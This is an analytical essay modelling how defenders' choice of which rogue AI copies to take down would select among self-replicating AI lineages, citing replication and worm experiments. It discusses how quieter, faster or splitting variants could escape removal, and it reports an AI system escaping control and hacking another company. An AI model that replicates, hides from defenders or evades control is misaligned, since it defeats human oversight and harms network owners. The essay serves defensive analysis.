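# Takedown Priorities as a Selection Pressure on Rogue AI Variants

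## What rogue AI lineages are and how a takedown can select among them

A rogue AI is an AI agent that runs and acts outside the control of any person or organisation. If such an agent could copy itself, the copies descended from one ancestor would form a lineage. Lineages could differ in how fast they grow, with some doubling every three days and others every ten, and in how much suspicious network traffic they send. Copies that inherit different traits of this kind belong to different variants.

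A takedown is any action that stops a copy of a rogue AI, such as seizing the server it runs on, cleaning the device or closing the account it uses. The defenders carrying out takedowns would be companies, police forces and device owners. With more copies running than they could remove at once, defenders would have to choose targets, and their choices would affect which lineages left descendants. A rule for ranking targets is therefore a selection pressure, even if no one intends it, just as the mesh size of a fishing net affects which fish live to breed. The effect of this pressure is less clear. Targeting the largest lineages might cancel the advantage of copying fast. Takedowns might instead favor lineages that are harder to notice, or they might matter little compared with how people design AI systems and how often new ones escape.

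Nobody has yet documented a self-sustaining population of this kind, so the evidence comes from models, laboratory tests and analogy.

### What a copy consists of

An agent is built around a large language model, which consists of weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Software lets the model run commands and use the internet, and some text sets out its character and tasks. An agent can replicate by copying the weights, or by copying the text alone and running it on somebody else's model.

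Copying the weights is the harder way. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built the RepliBench tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, split the job into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them on new computers, and staying on those computers for long periods. The difficulty depends a good deal on the model's size. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a 768-megabyte model with one billion parameters (individual weights) on a cheap household computer. For the largest models, the sceptics in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* pointed out that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic.

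Text files are tiny compared with model weights. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. It keeps an agent's personality in one text file and its operating rules in another, and loads both at the start of every session. *Personality self replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes how an agent of this sort could spread by copying those few files, and briefly warns that evolution could make the problem escalate. An agent without its own weights depends on a model that someone else runs, and whoever runs the model can withdraw access.

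Some cases are mixed. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an experimental worm that put a full copy of its model only on machines with a graphics processor powerful enough to run it. Copies of the worm on weaker devices sent their queries to those machines. In a lineage like this, removing some members would cut off several others, at least for a while, so a count of infected devices can be a poor guide to how much a takedown achieves.

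### How things stand in late 2026

In May, Euronews (2026) reported that Palisade Research, an American research group, had got models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba to break into laboratory computers with deliberately planted flaws, copy themselves there and use the new copies to continue attacking.

In June Guan's team published a longer test. They released their worm 15 separate times on an isolated network of 33 machines, all with common, real-world weaknesses, and let it run for seven days each time. On average it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and placed working copies on 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. From a single starting copy, that is roughly one doubling every 1.6 days, on a network small enough for targets to run short. The longest chain of descent ran to seven generations, and the average run reached about five. The worm used a model that anyone can download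 and run on a single graphics processor. The team left out features that would have hidden the worm and added others to contain it.

The most discussed tests came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) examined whether small models could spread across cheap household electronics. Zhou and Freeman reported that a model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. They also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, at about $55 each, and it produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, or roughly a thousand words an hour. In a third test, they set up eight cloud machines to imitate Android devices and instructed a worm to reach them all. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model with downloadable weights, reached all eight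 in four of five trials. Smaller models completed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

From this, Zhou and Freeman concluded that small models might be months away from replicating on such devices. They expected these replicators to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, and to be hard to shut down because they would have no central point to switch off.

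Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that Anthropic's self-replication experiment "was engineered to succeed." He objected that Anthropic's own testing software launched the agents, the researchers told them to spread, and the target machines required no login (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of *The Register* made similar complaints, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

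Much of this is undisputed. Zhou and Freeman call their spreading result an upper bound because of the open access, and Saxton quotes their admission that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The model directing the copying also ran on a separate server, since the imitation devices were too small to run it. Their forecast that a small model would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 assumes that progress continues at its past rate, and The Dispute Index notes that they call it a rough estimate. Kurtzer's complaint that the tests involved no hacking applies less to the June experiment, where the worm had to break into machines, although the researchers had made them vulnerable. The doubling time of days is a projection, and nobody has measured it on real household devices.

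AI systems have already escaped human control outside the laboratory. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that in July, a system trained to look for digital vulnerabilities escaped control and hacked another company. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, wrote in October that AI systems had broken into other people's computers and out of their own confinement, but that full escape was still hypothetical. Public reporting from November and early December 2026 seems to contain no documented case of AI copies sustaining themselves in the wild. This is limited evidence that no such population exists, since reporters would miss one that drew little attention.

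### Why defenders would have to choose

Older computer worms carry a fixed set of break-in techniques, so patching the flaws they rely on stops them everywhere at once, and defenders don't need to rank copies for removal. An AI-driven worm can work out a new approach for each machine. Guan and colleagues found that theirs could exploit flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended, so a single patch still leaves other ways in. Defenders would then have to patch machines and also remove copies one machine or account at a time.

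Suppose 10,000 copies are running and their number doubles every three days. Defenders must take down about 2,300 a day to hold the total steady. A team that can take down only 1,000 a day will fall behind and must choose which 1,000 to target. Nolan explains that with small downloadable models, there is no company to ask for help, because anyone can obtain the model and nobody controls where it runs. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports Anthropic's advice to make devices harder to infect but also "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

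Defenders don't always have to choose which copies to take down first. If every copy in a lineage depends on one commercial model, the provider may be able to cut them all off together. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a text-based worm that spreads between OpenClaw agents and found that OpenClaw's existing isolation setting stopped it completely. But none of the public configurations they examined used the controls that would break the infection cycle. Ranking targets matters most for copies that have their own model weights and for file-based agents whose owners haven't enabled such controls.

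### When a takedown selects

Natural selection requires that individuals differ in some trait, that offspring resemble their parents in that trait, and that the trait affect how many offspring individuals leave. A trait can do this by making early death more or less likely, since death ends reproduction.

Rogue AI agents could meet all these conditions. Copying errors would supply little of the variation, because a computer can copy a file of weights exactly, but differences could arise when an agent moved to another model or rewrote its own instructions. Zhang and colleagues saw something close to mutation in their text worm. When agents passed the text on as a fixed file, it stayed almost unchanged, and chains of infection averaged between four and five steps out of a possible five. When each agent's language model had to rewrite the text, the wording grew vaguer and weaker with every step,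 and chains averaged only three.

Inheritance doesn't have to run through the weights either. In one of Anthropic's tests, small models left notes for later copies of themselves, and success at setting up on a device rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The test measured installation, not spread, but it clearly shows descendants benefiting from something their ancestors learned. Software can pass on everything it learns this way, whereas animals pass on very little.

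A population of ten copies is enough to show what a takedown adds. Six are a noisy variant that constantly probes the network, and four are a quiet variant. Defenders remove five of the ten copies.

If a takedown removes three of six noisy copies and two of four quiet ones, the noisy share stays at 60%. When the survivors double, the population is back to six noisy and four quiet copies, so the takedown has delayed the agents without changing the mix.

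Now suppose the noise attracts attention, and defenders remove four noisy copies and one quiet one. Two noisy and three quiet copies remain. After these double, there are ten copies again, but now four are noisy and six are quiet, so the majority has reversed. The defenders did the same amount of work in both cases, but they selected between variants only in the second, because their chance of removing a copy depended on its variant.

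The trait also has to be heritable. If the four unlucky copies were noisy only because of the machines they had landed on, the survivors' offspring would be as likely to end up on such machines as the previous generation was, and the population would return to its old mix. Chance can also change the mix without any selection. If defenders removed five of the ten copies at random, they would take three noisy and two quiet ones, leaving the shares unchanged, in only 48% of cases. In the rest, the shares would shift by chance, which biologists call drift. Drift matters much less among thousands of copies, but a new lineage begins with very few.

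### Uniform cleanup as the baseline

To see what targeted removal does, one needs a picture of removal that targets nobody. The epidemic model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to their results provides one. They imagined 40,000 agents, each in contact with five others per cycle of interaction. An infected agent passes the worm on at the rate they had measured, and in every cycle each infected agent has the same probability of being clean again by the end, after which it can catch the worm once more. The infected share settles where new infections balance cleanups:

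infected share = 1 − c/β

Here β is the rate of spread, equal to ln(1 + contacts × success rate), and c is the rate of cleanup, equal to −ln(1 − probability of cleanup per cycle). For the most susceptible language model tested, the success rate was 84%, so β is ln(5.2), or about 1.65. If half of all infected agents are cleaned each cycle, c is about 0.69, and 58% of agents are infected at any time, compared with 37% for the most resistant model. If only 5% are cleaned each cycle, even a population of the most resistant model ends up about 95% infected. These projections use laboratory success rates and assume that all agents are equally well connected, which real agents are not.

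The model has a single cleanup rate, so two variants of the worm would lose the same fraction of their copies each cycle. Cleanup would reduce both without directly favouring either.

The selection coefficient makes this exact. Let r be a variant's replication propensity, the number of copies each copy makes per day before any removal, and d its removal rate, the chance per day that defenders take a given copy down. The variant's net growth rate is r − d. For variants 1 and 2, the selection coefficient is the difference between their net growth rates:

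s = (r₁ − d₁) − (r₂ − d₂)

If s stays constant, the ratio of variant 1 to variant 2 is multiplied by e^(st) after t days. If one variant doubles every three days (r = 0.231) and another every four (r = 0.173), then without takedowns s is 0.058 per day, and the ratio of fast to slow copies doubles every 12 days. A fast variant that starts as one copy in a hundred makes up half the population after about 80 days. If defenders remove both variants at a rate of 0.1 per day, the fast one needs more than five days to double and the slow one more than nine. This helps defenders, but the two removal rates cancel in the formula, so s is still 0.058 and the fast variant takes over on the same schedule in a smaller population.

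That result holds while there are plenty of new machines to infect. When they run short, selection becomes density-dependent, meaning that a variant's growth depends on the absolute number of copies present. In a nearly saturated population, fast copiers have few machines left to infect, so their speed gives them little advantage. Cleanup frees machines and restores that advantage. In the epidemic model, a rare variant that spreads 10% faster than the established one gains on it by about 0.5% per cycle under light cleanup and about 7% under heavy cleanup. Even-handed removal can therefore change how quickly selection works, although the advantage still comes from copying and not from any preference of the defenders.

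Defenders' limited capacity also creates density dependence. Removing 50 copies a day eliminates half of a population of 100 on the first day, but only 0.005% of a population of a million.

A variant's growth is frequency-dependent if it changes with the variant's share of the population, regardless of the population's size. The dependence is negative if the variant does worse as its share rises. A takedown team that always spends most of its effort on the most common variant imposes negative frequency dependence, whether that variant has 60 copies out of 100 or 600,000 out of a million.

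### Most numerous and most visible

In the ten-copy example, the noisy variant was both the larger and the easier to notice, so "go after the worst one" could have meant targeting the larger variant or the more noticeable one. In the next round, these are different variants.

Defenders who target the more numerous variant in a population of six noisy copies and four quiet ones start by removing four noisy copies and one quiet one. After the survivors double, there are four noisy copies and six quiet ones. The quiet variant is now more numerous, so defenders remove four quiet copies and one noisy one, and doubling returns the population to six noisy and four quiet. In both rounds, the rule protects the rarer variant.

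Defenders who target the more visible variant begin with the same five removals. In the second round they again remove four noisy copies and one quiet one, which eliminates the noisy variant. The five remaining quiet copies double to ten.

A variant counts as numerous because of its share of the population, and it loses that status as its share shrinks. Detectability, or how easily defenders notice a copy, doesn't depend on how many similar copies exist. A copy that has to move hundreds of gigabytes of weights is conspicuous even if it is the only one of its kind, while a small text file is inconspicuous even if there are thousands of them. In practice, defenders may struggle to tell whether a variant is numerous or just easy to detect, because they work from reports, and many reports can come from many copies or from a few very conspicuous ones.

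## The view that targeting the largest lineage cancels the advantage of copying fast

Copying fast helps a lineage only by making it numerous. If defenders target the most numerous lineage, a fast one will sooner or later become their main target and lose a larger fraction of its copies than slow lineages, which mostly escape attention if they stay small. These heavier losses would eventually cancel the advantage of copying fast.

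Defenders have good reasons to concentrate on large lineages. Once an analyst has worked out how one copy restarts itself after a reboot, that knowledge helps remove every similar copy, so a day spent on a lineage of 8,000 copies removes more copies than a day spent on a lineage of 80. Large lineages also provide more samples to study and more victims who complain. Ecologists have proposed that viruses may similarly keep dominant strains of bacteria in check, because a virus spreads best in whichever strain is most common.

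But a lineage can attract most of the takedowns without being at a disadvantage, since random removal takes the same fraction of every variant. If 800 of 1,000 copies are fast and defenders remove 100 in a day, the takedowns work against the fast variant only if more than 80 of them fall on it. The view therefore holds only if takedown effort against a variant rises more than proportionally with its number of copies.

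### The focus exponent

Ecologists face the same difficulty when they study predators, since a predator with no preference at all will still eat more of the common prey. Greenwood and Elton published a formula in 1979 that separates preference from mere abundance. Harvey and White (1990), in *Prey selection by larvae of Pyrrhosoma nymphula*, write it out in a form equivalent to this:

eaten₁ / eaten₂ = (V × available₁ / available₂)^b

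V measures a predator's preference for prey type 1 regardless of how common that type is. The exponent b measures how the predator responds to abundance. If b is 1, the predator takes the two types in proportion to their numbers, adjusted for V. If b is above 1, it takes disproportionately many of the more common type.

For takedowns, b is the focus exponent, which measures how steeply defenders' effort rises with a variant's abundance. V would measure how much easier one variant is to notice than the other. V is 1 in the calculations below, so the variants differ only in how fast they copy and how many copies each has.

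If there are 800 fast copies and 200 slow ones, and defenders remove 100 in total, the split depends on b. The fast variant is 4 times as common, so at b = 2 it has 4², or 16, times as many removals, which is about 94 against 6. It loses nearly 12% of its copies, while the slow variant loses only 3%. At b = 0, defenders remove 50 of each, which is 6% of the fast copies and 25% of the slow ones. Whenever b is below 1, the more common variant loses a smaller share of its copies.

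b may not be above 1. The damselfly larvae that Harvey and White tested had values statistically indistinguishable from 1, and no one appears to have measured b for people who take down software. The value used most often below, b = 2, was chosen only for convenience.

### A model with two variants

The following illustrative model uses invented numbers, but they fit the doubling time, measured in days, that Zhou and Freeman expect for small AI replicators.

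Let p be the fast variant's share of the population, q = 1 − p the slow variant's share, and Δr the gap between their replication propensities. Defenders remove an average of e copies per running copy per day. If they take down 1,000 copies a day from a population of 10,000, e is 0.10.

In a population of N copies, defenders remove eN a day. They divide their effort between the variants in the ratio p^b to q^b, which means that a fraction p^b/(p^b + q^b) of the removals falls on the fast variant. Dividing those removals among the pN fast copies gives the fast variant's removal rate:

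d_fast = e × p^(b−1) / (p^b + q^b)

The slow variant's rate has q^(b−1) on top instead. Subtracting the difference in removal rates from the difference in copying gives the selection coefficient:

s = Δr − e(p^(b−1) − q^(b−1)) / (p^b + q^b)

When b is 1, p^(b−1) and q^(b−1) both equal 1 and cancel, leaving s = Δr. If defenders target each lineage in proportion to its numbers, they therefore have no effect on selection, however many copies they remove.

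In an example with b = 2, Δr = 0.05 and e = 0.10, the slow variant doubles about every 3.8 days if the fast one doubles every three. When each has half the population, their removal rates are equal, and the fast variant gains at the full 0.05 per day. When the fast variant has 80%, its removal rate is 0.118, against 0.029 for the slow variant. That difference of 0.088 exceeds the growth gap, so s is −0.038 and the fast variant's share shrinks. The two effects balance at a share of about 63%, and the fast variant's share moves towards that level from either side.

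For b = 2, the balance point has a simple form:

fast copies / slow copies = √((e + Δr) / (e − Δr))

With these numbers the ratio is √3, or about 1.7 fast copies for every slow one. Under the formula, the view holds at this value of b only if e is larger than Δr. Otherwise there is no balance point, and the fast variant takes over.

Targeting the largest lineage increases the advantage of copying fast while the fast variant is rare. At a share of 10%, s is about 0.15 per day, three times what faster copying alone would provide, because nearly all the takedowns fall on the slow majority. A fast variant that begins as one copy in a hundred reaches half the population in 36 days, compared with 92 days if defenders removed the same number of copies at random. Any new fast variant starts out rare, so defenders who target the largest lineage will help it spread. Ranking lineages by growth rate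 instead of size could avoid this, but it requires defenders to track changes in small populations.

At the balance point, both variants grow at the same net rate, so copying fast no longer gives an advantage. The practical gain for defenders is modest. With the fast variant at 63%, the whole population doubles every 6.2 days. If the fast variant had taken over completely and defenders kept removing the same fraction of copies, the population would double every 5.3 days.

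### What happens when the population outgrows the defenders

The calculation so far keeps e at 0.10, which assumes that defenders' capacity grows with the population. A real team might be limited to 1,000 takedowns a day. Starting from 10,000 copies at the balance point, the population would reach 20,000 in about five days, and e would fall to 0.05.

At b = 2, that is enough to eliminate the reversal. The difference between the two variants' removal rates can approach e as the fast variant nears 100% of the population, but it cannot exceed e. With e and Δr both at 0.05, takedowns can no longer outweigh the growth gap at any share. The fast variant keeps gaining, slowly at first, then faster as the population grows further.

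The ceiling lasts longer when defenders focus more steeply on the largest lineage. The table gives the share at which the fast variant settles when Δr is 0.05 and defenders can remove 1,000 copies a day. Each column treats the population as fixed at the size shown.

| Focus exponent b | 10,000 copies (e = 0.10) | 20,000 copies (e = 0.05) | 40,000 copies (e = 0.025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |
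| 1.5 | 77% | no ceiling | no ceiling |
| 2 | 63% | no ceiling | no ceiling |
| 3 | 57% | 67% | no ceiling |
| All effort on the larger variant | 50% | 50% | no ceiling |

Once the population reaches 40,000 copies, no value of b is high enough to cancel the fast variant's advantage. Even if every takedown hit the fast variant when it made up just over half the population, its removal rate would be about twice e, or 0.05, which is no more than the growth gap. The population would grow from 20,000 to 40,000 in about four days, so a team with fixed capacity would have less than ten days in total before focusing on the larger variant stopped making a decisive difference.

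Predators can face a similar limit. *Exploring context dependency in eco‐evolutionary patterns with the stick insect Timema cristinae* describes an earlier field experiment in which selection against poorly camouflaged insects weakened at high density, probably because the predators were full. However, the paper's own data showed the opposite of a pattern predicted from this explanation. Crowding might also lower b itself. In some of the bird experiments discussed in *Frequency-dependent selection by wild birds promotes polymorphism in model salamanders*, the advantage shifted from the rare form to the common one when the artificial prey were dense.

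The view is most accurate when defenders are already keeping up. To hold the total number of copies steady in this example, they would need an e of about 0.21, and at b = 2 the fast variant would then settle at 56% of copies. When defenders are falling behind, targeting the largest lineage offsets less of the fast variant's advantage, and this is also when that variant causes the most trouble.

### Late starts and old counts

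Putting all effort into the larger variant can succeed or fail depending on when defenders start, even though it looks like the safest choice in the table. Suppose the fast variant still doubles every three days and the slow one now takes 8.6 days, so Δr is 0.15. Defenders again remove 10% of the population a day.

While the fast variant has more than half the population, it suffers every removal, and its removal rate is e/p. The slow variant's rate is zero. The selection coefficient is therefore

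s = 0.15 − 0.10/p

which equals zero when p is two thirds. At a share of 60%, the fast variant's removal rate is 0.167 per day, slightly more than the growth gap, so its share falls. At 80%, the same number of removals falls on a larger group of fast copies, and the rate is only 0.125. The fast variant then goes on gaining until the slow one is all but gone.

If the fast variant's share of the population drops below half, defenders switch to removing the slow variant and the fast one recovers. A fast variant that starts below two thirds therefore ends up hovering around half, with about seven of every eight removals targeting it. One that starts above two thirds takes over, even though the defenders follow the same rule and remove the same fraction of the population.

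Defenders have little time to act. Without takedowns, a variant with this advantage grows from half the population to two thirds in 4.6 days. Defenders who take a week to organise after the variants draw level will act too late, unless they can increase their capacity to make up for the delay.

Defenders also need to know which variant is larger, and their counts may be out of date. With Δr back at 0.05 and e at 0.10, perfect information would hold the fast variant at half the population. If the counts are three days old, defenders keep targeting the slow variant for three days after the fast one has overtaken it, then keep targeting the fast variant for three days after it has fallen back below half. The fast variant's share swings between about 37% and 72%. If the counts are slightly more than six days old, defenders keep removing slow copies for so long that they wipe out the slow variant.

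A gentler rule such as b = 2 would be less prone to this, because effort shifts gradually as the shares change. Still, a week's delay isn't long compared with past outbreaks. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) reported that after the Code-Red worm of 2001, most machines took sixteen days to be rid of the flaw it had exploited, and thousands were still unpatched after six weeks. That delay was in repair rather than counting, but both depend on many separate owners noticing a problem and acting on it.

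### Removing copies or removing lineages

All of these limits apply when defenders remove copies one at a time, but some actions affect a whole lineage at once. If every copy is controlled from one server, seizing that server may disable them all. Defenders can also write a signature, a description of some feature that all the copies share, and use it to block or delete every copy that matches.

Moore and colleagues compared these two approaches in simulations of a worm like Code-Red, which had infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. In the first, defenders kept a list of infected machines and blocked traffic from each one, so every new infection required a new entry. In the second, they blocked all traffic that matched the worm's signature, so a single update covered every copy. To keep infections to 1% of vulnerable machines over 24 hours, defenders using the list had to react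 to each infection within 20 minutes, while those using the signature had two hours to react to the outbreak.

The difference persisted for a worm that searched for targets ten times as fast. Defenders had three minutes with the list and 18 minutes with the signature to limit that worm to 10% of vulnerable machines. These are best cases, because the simulation let every uninfected machine receive and apply the block immediately. In a more realistic version, where filters protected the customer networks of three quarters of the organisations that make up the internet, the Code-Red-like worm could still infect more than a quarter of vulnerable machines.

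The simulations model blocking a worm's spread, not removing existing copies. They are still relevant to selection between variants, because lowering a variant's replication propensity by 0.05 changes the selection coefficient by the same amount as raising its removal rate by 0.05.

Removal by lineage changes the value of b that the view needs. Let k be the removal rate that a lineage would suffer if defenders gave it all their attention. If each variant is a single lineage and defenders divide their attention in the ratio p^b to q^b, then

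s = Δr − k(p^b − q^b) / (p^b + q^b)

The exponents here are b, rather than b − 1 as in the formula for removing individual copies, because a signature hits the same fraction of a lineage whether it has 80 copies or 8,000, so the defenders' effort is not divided among the copies. The neutral rule is now b = 0, which means equal attention to both lineages. Any b above 0 works against the larger lineage.

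Defenders who simply spend their time in proportion to numbers can therefore impose a ceiling. At b = 1, the formula becomes s = Δr − k(p − q), and the fast variant settles at

p = ½(1 + Δr/k)

With Δr at 0.05 and k at 0.10, that is 75%. The same rule had no effect on selection when defenders removed copies individually.

Population growth doesn't weaken this kind of removal either, as long as the signature keeps working, because k does not depend on the number of copies. A late start also matters less, because if k exceeds Δr, defenders who put all their attention on the larger lineage push a fast variant back to half from any starting share, including 90%. If k is smaller than Δr, the fast variant takes over here too.

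How far defenders could act against whole rogue AI lineages would depend on what the copies have in common. The largest models would be the easiest to act against. Nolan reports that some are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters and that models this large have to run in data centres, where their developers can more easily monitor them and shut them down. Some smaller agents might also share a weak point. Zhou and Freeman mention that a worm could download its weights from a public site at each new machine instead of carrying them. Blocking that download could stop a whole lineage from spreading, but copies already running would remain.

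Small models that carry their own weights between household devices are harder to remove as a group. A signature based on the weights would also match the files of everyone who downloaded the same model for ordinary use. A signature based on behaviour might soon stop working. Moore and colleagues point out that if a worm changed its form on every machine, each copy would need its own signature, and filtering by signature would work no better than a list of infected machines. The worm that Guan and colleagues built already devises different attacks for different machines. Defenders may have to remove such models copy by copy, which requires b to be above 1 and removal capacity to keep pace with growth.

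### When more than one lineage copies fast

The two-variant model treats the fast variant as one target. In practice, fast copying could appear in several unrelated lineages, perhaps because they all switched to the same efficient AI model. Defenders who rank lineages by size would then see several medium-sized targets instead of one large one.

Suppose there are ten lineages, and defenders remove copies individually with b = 2, e = 0.10 and Δr = 0.05. If one lineage is fast and nine are slow, the fast lineage settles at about 15% of the population and each slow one at 9% to 10%. This is better for the defenders than the 63% in the two-variant case, because the fast lineage becomes the largest at a much lower share.

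If nine lineages are fast and one is slow, each fast lineage settles at about 10.5% of the population and the slow one at 5.4%. No lineage dominates, yet fast copiers make up nearly 95% of the total. The rule limits the size of each lineage but does little to limit how common fast copying is. Defenders could bring the fast copiers back down to 63% by treating all nine lineages as a single target, but they would first have to recognise that the nine had speed in common, which they couldn't learn by counting copies.

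A fast lineage could also benefit from splitting. If some of its descendants changed enough for defenders to count them separately, each branch would look smaller and attract less takedown effort, even though the total number of fast copies was the same.

### Why the rule cannot finish the job

When b is above 1 and defenders remove individual copies, a variant's removal rate approaches zero as it becomes rare. A fast variant is therefore best placed to recover when it is close to extinction, because it has its full growth advantage while takedowns fall almost entirely on its rival. In a small population, chance could still eliminate its last few copies.

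A rule with b below 1 could eliminate a rare fast variant. If defenders divided their removals equally between the variants, a fast variant at 10% of the population would have a removal rate of 0.5 per day, against 0.056 for the slow majority. But the rule would work against any rare variant, so if the fast variant already made up 90% of the population, the same policy would eliminate the slow one.

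Because rare variants are seldom removed, a newcomer can also spread even if it copies more slowly than the established variant. In a population made up entirely of a variant that doubles every three days, with e at 0.10 and b at 2, a new variant suffers almost no removals while it is rare. It can therefore increase as long as its replication propensity is less than 0.10 below that of the established variant. A variant that doubles every 5.3 days would just about meet this condition.

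This supports part of the view, since takedowns aimed at the largest lineage can make speed matter less and let slower variants survive alongside faster ones. However, a variant that copies even faster than the established one also starts out rare, so it gets the same protection from takedowns on top of its greater speed. Targeting the largest lineage can therefore limit each fast variant's share without stopping even faster ones from appearing.

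Targeting the largest lineage can at most limit the fast variant's share of the population, and only while defenders have enough capacity and can recognise the variant as one target. The number of fast copies can still grow. In the example where the fast variant settles at 63% of the population, the total population and the number of fast copies both keep doubling every 6.2 days.

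## The view that takedowns favour lineages that are harder to notice

Defenders can only take down copies they have noticed. According to the rival view, this matters more than how defenders rank lineages by size. The copies they miss produce the next generation, so the population becomes harder to notice without necessarily becoming slower.

In Greenwood and Elton's formula, detectability affects V, not b, so the takedown pressure on a noisy variant doesn't ease when it becomes rare, and defenders can wipe it out. That is a benefit if the noisy copies also do the most damage. But nothing in the rule stops a quiet variant from taking over.

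Several writers expect AI agents to evolve to be harder to notice. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises an April 2026 article by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They warn that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help AI systems escape that control, as antibiotics have selected for resistant bacteria. *Persona Parasitology*, a forum post about AI characters that people spread by posting text online, predicts that if AI companies suppress these characters, subtler and better camouflaged ones will appear within months.

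*Personality self replicators* applies the evolutionary argument to agents that copy themselves as text files. Such an agent mutates whenever it adds to its personality files or its history. The agents that spread best leave the most descendants, so later generations should be better at surviving and spreading, and probably more inclined to try. The post says the first challenge in shutting down such an agent is noticing it, because one that does no visible harm looks like any other web application that queries a language model. These agents can also solve problems, so a lineage might become harder to notice because its conspicuous members were taken down, because the remaining members changed their own behaviour, or both.

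These predictions rest largely on analogy. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer a critic who accepts that uncontrolled AI evolution would be dangerous but thinks they exaggerate how close it is. They point to laboratory tests in which AI systems copied themselves, but acknowledge that this copying is not yet a result of evolution.

### A fast variant that makes little noise

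A population with three variants shows how quietness could spread without speed disappearing. The numbers are invented rates per copy per day.

| Variant | Replication propensity | Removal rate | Net growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy and fast | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Quiet and fast | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Quiet and slow | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Without takedowns, the noisy fast variant would grow fastest, although it would take 35 days to double its numbers relative to the quiet fast variant. With takedowns, the noisy fast variant and the quiet slow one grow equally quickly, and the quiet fast variant outgrows both by 0.07 per day. If the quiet fast variant starts as one copy in a hundred, it makes up half the population after about 66 days.

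Takedowns have favoured a variant that is both quiet and fast. Once it has taken over, the average replication propensity is 0.18, up from about 0.15 at the start, when the other two variants were equally common. The population now doubles every 4.6 days instead of every 8.6.

Defenders who judged the population by the copies they caught would be slow to notice the shift toward quieter variants. On day 66, the noisy fast variant is a quarter of the population but accounts for 60% of takedowns. The quiet fast variant doesn't make up the majority of takedowns until about day 78.

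The example assumes that defenders remove every copy they notice, which becomes unrealistic as the population grows. At the start, there are 10,000 copies and defenders make about 700 takedowns a day. By day 66, there are 3.8 million copies and defenders would have to make about 190,000 takedowns a day.

Suppose instead that takedowns are limited to 700 a day and that detectability still determines how they are divided among the variants. After about 12 days, there are about 39,000 copies, and the average copy is much less likely to be caught. The noisy fast variant is then growing as quickly as the quiet fast one, and afterwards it grows faster. The quiet fast variant loses its advantage before it reaches 2% of the population.

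This view therefore has the same weakness as the view that targeting the largest lineage cancels the advantage of speed, since both require defenders to keep up with the copying. How well they must keep up depends on how much more slowly the quiet variant copies. If it copied as fast as the noisy one, even a few takedowns would favour it, as long as they removed a larger share of the noisy copies.

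### When speed and noise go together

Takedowns could still slow copying down if fast copiers were always easy to notice, because selection against one trait also changes any other trait that tends to be inherited with it. For example, a farmer who keeps seed only from the shortest plants may end up with smaller ears of grain, even without considering ear size.

Evolutionary biologists write this as

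Δz = Gβ

Here Δz is the change in the average of each trait. G describes how much each trait varies between variants and how strongly the traits are correlated. β is the effect each trait has on growth when the others stay the same.

For copies that inherit their traits exactly, β is simple. Net growth is replication propensity minus removal rate, r − d, so β is +1 for r and −1 for d. The equation then gives two results:

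daily change in average r = variance of r − covariance of r and d

daily change in average d = covariance of r and d − variance of d

The covariance is positive if variants that copy faster also tend to lose more copies. The average copying rate falls only if the covariance exceeds the variance of r, which means that each extra 0.01 of copying must come with more than 0.01 of extra removal, on average across the population.

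If half the copies are noisy and fast and the other half are quiet and slow, the variances of the copying and removal rates and their covariance are all 0.0025, so neither average changes. If defenders raised the noisy variant's removal rate from 0.12 to 0.15, the average copying rate would fall by 0.00075 a day, because the noisy copies they target are also the fast ones.

The quiet fast variant breaks that link. When each of the three variants in the table makes up a third of the population, the variance of r is about 0.0019 and the covariance is only 0.0014. The average copying rate now rises by about 0.0005 a day, while the average removal rate falls by about 0.0006.

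In the equation, a difference in removal rate has the same effect as an equal difference in copying rate, so the trait that varies more responds more strongly. The equation therefore doesn't support the general claim that control selects most strongly for escape. Nobody has measured either trait in rogue AI.

Speed and noisiness might not go together. An agent that needs ten attempts to set up each copy would probably be both slower and noisier than one that succeeds at the first attempt, so more capable models could be both faster and quieter. Müller and his co-authors make a similar point about control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Animal breeders have mostly selected for traits that don't affect whether people can control the animals, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could make them harder to control even if nobody wants that.

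Agents might also exchange traits. *Personality self replicators* notes that file-based agents could split and combine without the boundaries that separate most animal species. A fast lineage could then become harder to notice by taking traits from a slow, quiet one, without needing a suitable mutation of its own.

### Organisms that stopped copying when tested

The closest direct experiment involved digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes the experiment. Charles Ofria was studying how these organisms cope with high mutation rates. They could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks, and Ofria wanted to prevent such improvements so they wouldn't obscure the effects of robustness to mutation.

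Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population.

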